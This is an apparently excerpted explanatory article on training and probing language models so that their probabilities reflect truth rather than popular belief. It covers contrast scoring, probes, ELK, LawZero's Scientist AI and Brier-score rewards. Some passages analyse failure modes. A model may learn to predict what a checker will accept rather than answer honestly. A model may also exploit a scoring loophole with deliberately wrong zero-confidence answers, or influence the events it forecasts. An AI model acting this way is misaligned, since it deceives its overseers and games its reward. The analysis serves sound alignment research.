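| Well-known fact | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Obscure fact | −3.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Well-known myth | −1.4 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 45% |

The myth is much more likely to appear in text than the obscure fact, but it gets a lower probability of being true. The two facts get the same probability of being true, although one is much more familiar.

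Dividing by length also pulls the results towards 50%. If the well-known fact has six tokens, its total evidence is 3, which would give 95% instead of 62%.

Srey and colleagues tested 12 pairs of base and post-trained models on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, covering animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts. The table compares their method with a rescaled form of P(True), the probability that the model answers "True", and with the probability the model assigns to the statement itself. The ranking score is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

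| Method | Calibration error, English | Ranking, English | Calibration error, all languages | Ranking, all languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast | 0.158 | 0.778 | 0.115 | 0.689 |
| P(True), rescaled | 0.236 | 0.744 | 0.206 | 0.694 |
| Statement probability | 0.123 | 0.552 | 0.129 | 0.567 |

The study doesn't report the method's plain accuracy. A similar method that picks whichever prompt makes the statement more likely was right on 65% of the English statements and 60% overall.

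The low calibration error does not by itself show that the method can tell true statements from false ones, because always answering 50% would give an error of zero on a test with equal numbers of each. The contrast method did best on calibration in Hindi and Thai, where its ranking scores were only about 0.6, and Srey and colleagues suggest that this was partly because its probabilities were bunched together. The method also needs a good guess at the share of true statements. When the researchers varied the share of false statements between 10% and 90% without adjusting for it, the calibration error rose from 0.1 to as much as 0.4.

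They also prove that the calibration error shrinks when the two likelihoods have the same errors. If the errors in the log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 0.35 when they are unrelated and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9. These figures assume equal average errors and the right share of true statements. The effect of a rare word or clumsy phrasing cancels because it lowers both likelihoods, but the effect of a myth that people call true remains because it raises one and lowers the other.

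### Truth or what people call true

With a perfect text model, the contrast measures how often writers call a claim true rather than false. Suppose the training text introduces 100,000 statements as factually true and 100,000 as factually false, and the claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis appears 30 times in the first group and 10 times in the second. The undivided likelihoods have a ratio of 3 to 1, so the method gives the claim a 75% chance of being true, which is exactly the share of these 40 writers who called it true. As with P(True), this can be more accurate than counting how often people repeat a claim, but not when nobody has noticed that the claim is false.

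Probes have the same ambiguity. In the role-play experiments, the period's false beliefs scored low, but modern writers also call them false, so the scores could reflect either the truth or today's consensus. *Social Priors* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that probes follow the text. It fitted a probe to Qwen3-32B using simple statements about cities and translations, then applied it unchanged to copies of the model fine-tuned on text about different "worlds". In all 12 cases that the researchers could test, negating the claims of a copy's own world lowered their scores, and negating the claims of rival worlds raised them. This result would be expected if the statements that the probe scores as true include whatever the latest training text asserted.

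To tell whether a probe measures truth or what writers believed, researchers need claims on which the evidence and the writers disagree. Old text contains many false claims that its writers called true, but it may also lack the evidence against them. If a probe gives the luminiferous aether a high score in a model trained only on such text, the model may have had no way to form a separate estimate of the truth for the probe to find.

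Researchers could run a better test with text written for the purpose. They could invent a set of metals and include thousands of weighing records from which a model could work out which of any two metals is denser. For most pairs, the writers who say which metal is denser would agree with the records, but for the rest, 90% of those writers would state the opposite and call it factually true. The researchers would fit a probe only on the pairs where writers and records agree, then apply the probe and the contrast method to the remaining pairs.

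They would also need pairs that no writer discusses, to confirm that the model can work out densities from the records. If it can, they could change the 90% to 60% or 99% while keeping the records the same. A measure of what people call true should then change with the percentage, while a measure of truth should not.

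## Training methods that aim at truth instead of text

A probe can only find an estimate of truth that training has already produced. Developers could instead train a model to report one, for example by rewarding it when its answers to a set of questions match answers they trust. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that such a model might learn to answer honestly, by translating its own picture of the world into words, or might learn to predict what a person would answer.

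An honest model and a model that predicts what people would say give the same answers to questions people get right, so training data from those questions can't distinguish them. Suppose developers train on 1,000 questions, and the people who answered them were wrong about 50. The honest model matches 950 of the answers and a perfect predictor of people matches all 1,000, so training favours the predictor. If the developers delete the 50 mistakes, both models match all the remaining answers. If they correct the mistakes instead, a model that predicts ordinary people does worse than the honest one, but a model that predicts the people who made the corrections does just as well.

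Whether the model learns to answer honestly or to predict what people would answer depends partly on which is easier for the network to represent. Christiano saw reasons to expect that predicting people's answers would be easier. A model that predicts events well already has to predict what people say and do, so predicting their answers takes little more. Answering honestly requires translating between the model's internal representation and ordinary language, and that translation could take more information to specify. The wider problem of getting a model to report what it has learned is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

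Some proposals try to favour honest answers by changing the training data, and others by changing the reward.

### Recording claims as things people said

Scientist AI is a design from LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its core is a model, the Predictor, that takes a statement and returns a probability. A base model's target is the share of writers who continue a text in a given way. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the Predictor a different target:

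Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is anything the question takes as given, Dₙ is the set of n training records, and P₀ gives the probabilities before seeing any data. The target, the Bayesian posterior, is the probability that the statement is true given the records.

Bayes' rule treats the records as certain, so they have to be true, but a lot of text isn't. The design therefore sorts the data into two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that somebody said something, with the source and date. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but the record is still true because it states only that he wrote it.

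The claim about knuckle cracking would go through these steps:

1. A blogger writes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The sorting step turns this into "A health blogger wrote in 2019: cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", which is true whether or not the claim is.
2. A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the record. It has to include the claim itself, "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis". It might add that the blogger's parents disliked the noise.
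3. The Predictor gives each of these statements a probability. Training adjusts the probabilities so that they help to explain this record and all the others, including any measurements of people's joints.
4. A user enters the claim in the form reserved for facts and gets the probability that it is true. Someone who wants to know how common the claim is can ask how likely a blogger is to write it.

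Suppose a blogger is 1.5 times as likely to write a claim if it is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, one blog post raises the claim's probability to 60%. If the data also contains a study whose result is ten times as likely if the claim is false, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.15, a probability of 13%. The study would affect a base model's predictions mainly by changing what people write.

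### Why facts might explain text better than imitation does

Bengio and colleagues assume that the best explanations of the data will usually include facts about the world, because what people write is largely an effect of how things are. Whether a compound dissolves in water, for example, affects laboratory notes, safety leaflets and patents in several languages. A single variable for whether it dissolves can help explain all of these texts, whereas a model without that variable has to learn the habits of each kind of source separately. Facts also constrain one another. When two people contradict each other, the records of what they said can both be accurate, but at most one of their claims can be true.

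The argument is strongest for facts that influence what people write. Bloggers might repeat the warning about knuckles whether or not it was true. In that case the 1.5 in the example should be close to 1, and the blog posts would be almost no evidence. This is the right result for a myth, but the claim's probability then has to come from other evidence or, if there is none, from the prior. Requiring the Explainer to include the claim doesn't solve this, because a variable that explains nothing can take almost any value. Bengio and colleagues want the model to express uncertainty or decline to answer when the data contain little evidence about a claim. They describe their case for factual explanations as a set of assumptions that still need testing.

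### What the variable means

Since most claims in the Predictor's training data aren't labeled true or false, the variable for the knuckle claim could end up representing something other than its truth, such as whether most people would agree with it. Bengio and colleagues expect the way the variable is used to determine its meaning. It contains the same words people use, and it has to fit paraphrases, translations, logical consequences, contradictions and measurements. A variable with a different meaning should need a more complicated explanation, which training would tend to reject.

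Public opinion would pass most of these tests, just as it can satisfy the consistency condition of an unsupervised probe. Only evidence that contradicts public opinion can separate the two meanings. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much such evidence the data contains, and on whether the model applies what it learns from it to subjects without measurements.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio said this part could prove hard. He said he "can't completely rule out" that the variables' meanings would drift, and suggested checking them against an ordinary language model's answers. This could catch a variable that had come to mean something unrelated, but it would be less useful for telling truth from consensus, because those answers may follow the consensus too.

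The paper suggests a better check, which is to ask the model for both the probability that a claim is true and the probability that people would assert it. The test could use 100 known myths that vary in popularity. If the two probabilities rise and fall together, the variable has probably come to represent popularity.

### Who decides what counts as an observation

The people who design the sorting step decide which records count as facts. In the talk, Bengio classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts, like tweets. Other examples are less strict: LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, and the technical paper does the same with "the Earth orbits the Sun". Both statements are true, but they are conclusions from many measurements, and designers in 1500 could have listed the claim that the Sun orbits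 the Earth with the same confidence.

A sorting mistake is serious because a record treated as an observation gets a probability of 1, which no later evidence can lower. Bengio and colleagues accept that sorting may occasionally go wrong, and recommend checks on data quality and more caution where safety is at stake. Treating a doubtful record as a communication act is safer, since the record can still change the probability of its claim a lot if the source is reliable.

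But the rule leaves few observations if it is applied strictly. The X-ray study of knuckle crackers counted real patients, but a training set would normally contain only the researchers' published account of the counts, which the rule treats as something they said. Bengio acknowledges that text in the factual form will be scarce. This is one reason to have the Explainer include whether each claim is true, so that the model practices judging facts even on subjects where it has no direct observations.

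Opinions and values are mostly represented as communication acts, so "Red is the best color" is recorded as something somebody said. Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the model would arrive at moral truths, if there are any.

### When the sources share an error

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on this text would learn to repeat the claim. They argue that if the text were relabelled, each repetition of the claim would only teach the model more about the people who wrote it.

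This works only if the model doesn't treat copies as independent evidence. Suppose ten bloggers make the claim about knuckles. If the model treats their posts as independent, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, and together they raise the probability from 50% to 98%. The contrary study then lowers it only to 85%. If the model infers that nine of the bloggers copied the first, all ten posts count as one, and the probability is 60% without the study and 13% with it. The sources and dates in the records could help the model detect copying.

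If every source makes the same mistake and no observation contradicts it, relabelling can't reveal the error. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may then be confidently wrong. A Bayesian posterior is calibrated to the truth on average across the worlds its prior allows, weighted by their prior probabilities. The real world is only one of these, and the prior may fit it poorly.

The paper's guarantee about confident errors has the same limit. It concerns cases where the Predictor is much more confident than the posterior, such as when it gives a statement a probability above 95% and the posterior gives it less than 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that these cases become rare with enough computation, provided that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior. The guarantee does not cover a falsehood to which both assign 99%, because the Predictor then matches the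 posterior, as it was trained to do.

### What LawZero has built

The paper lists requirements for the sorting step but gives no finished algorithm and reports no experiments. Exact Bayesian calculation is impractical at this scale, so a working system would need an approximation. The design calls for training the Predictor from scratch, but Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing language model on relabelled data could provide early evidence.

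Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These products will first be used to estimate whether another AI system's actions could cause harm, and to block those that are too risky.

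### Labelling text with its author and date

A simpler proposal is to keep training models to predict text, but attach the author, date and type of publication to each document in a fixed format. Users could then name a source directly in the prompt, as with the dates and web addresses that Hubinger and colleagues suggested.

The labels could mislead the model if they aren't used evenly. For example, if only academic papers had author labels, naming any author might make the model write like an academic. Developers could also check that the labels work in both directions. If the model writes a text in a particular author's style, it should give that author a high probability when asked who wrote it.

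Like prompting for a better author, this leaves the model calibrated to text and can't correct a mistake that the best writers share. Scientist AI keeps similar labels but adds a separate variable for whether the claim is true.

### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

Developers can also change the reward instead of the training text. They ask the model for the probability p that a claim is true, check whether it is, and penalize the model by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false).

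Suppose the model can't tell a group of claims apart, and a share q of them are true. If it states the same probability p for each, then

average penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can't change the last part, so the penalty is lowest when p = q, which is calibration to the truth. In the book of popular myths, 70% of passages assert each claim, but only 10% of the claims are true.

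| Stated probability | Average penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 70% (share of the text) | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% (share that are true) | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.10 |

Which scoring formula is used matters less than what it scores. Log loss would also be lowest at p = q. Pre-training teaches a model to match text frequencies because it applies log loss to the words somebody wrote, whereas here the score depends on whether the claim was true.

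The Brier score also rewards a model for telling different kinds of question apart. The model that was 90% confident on all 900 ordinary questions and 100 misconceptions had a calibration error of zero, but its Brier score is 0.09. A model that recognised the misconceptions, and assigned 0% confidence to its popular answers to them and 100% to its other answers, would have a Brier score of zero.

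Rewarding only correct answers has no such effect, because the model gets no extra reward for expressing uncertainty. This may be one reason post-training can damage calibration, as it did with GPT-4.

### Results from trivia and forecasting

If a model chooses its own answers, the Brier score has a loophole. The model could give an answer it expects to be wrong, state a confidence of 0% and avoid any penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding a point for a right answer:

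reward = c − (p − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with a chance q of being right, stated with confidence q, earns q − q(1 − q) = q² on average. A 60% answer therefore earns 0.36, while a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. The best policy is to give the most likely answer and an accurate probability.

They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. When rewarded only for right answers, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had always claimed to be certain. With the combined reward, it was right 62% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.03. Calibration also improved on other question sets, though by less.

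Forecasting questions are useful for training because their answers can't already be in the model's training text. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 forecasting questions, most of them synthetic. Combining seven of its predictions gave a Brier score of 0.193 on new questions, about as good as OpenAI's o1 model. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The model's combined predictions had a calibration error of 0.042, significantly better than o1's.

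Rewarding accurate forecasts is risky if the forecaster can influence events. In LawZero's example, a footballer playing for Brazil could forecast a defeat and then play badly to make the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out any training signal that depends on the effects of using the model's predictions. Developers can avoid the problem by training on past events, which the model's answers can't change, with later information removed.

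### Questions that nobody can check

Rewarding a model based on outcomes requires finding out what the outcomes were. This is possible for arithmetic, computer programs, rainfall and elections. It is much harder to find out whether executions deter murder, and a forecast about 2100 won't be resolved in time to train today's models. Questions of value may have no outcome to check.

The reward is also only as accurate as the answers used to check the model. If an answer key wrongly says that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, a model gets the lowest penalty by giving the myth a probability of 100%. Checking forecasts against what happened relies less on what people believe, but someone still has to record the result correctly.

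Training a model on questions that developers can check may not make its probabilities accurate on questions they can't check. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict their own accuracy on trivia, and these models were often badly calibrated on other kinds of question.

Christiano's problem applies here too. A model could learn to state the chance that a claim is true, or the chance that the checker will mark it true. The two strategies earn the same reward when the checker is right, but the second earns more when the checker is wrong. Developers could reduce the problem by asking for forecasts of new evidence, such as whether a planned trial will find that a treatment works. A model would have more difficulty predicting the result by repeating current opinion, although the trial could also be wrong.
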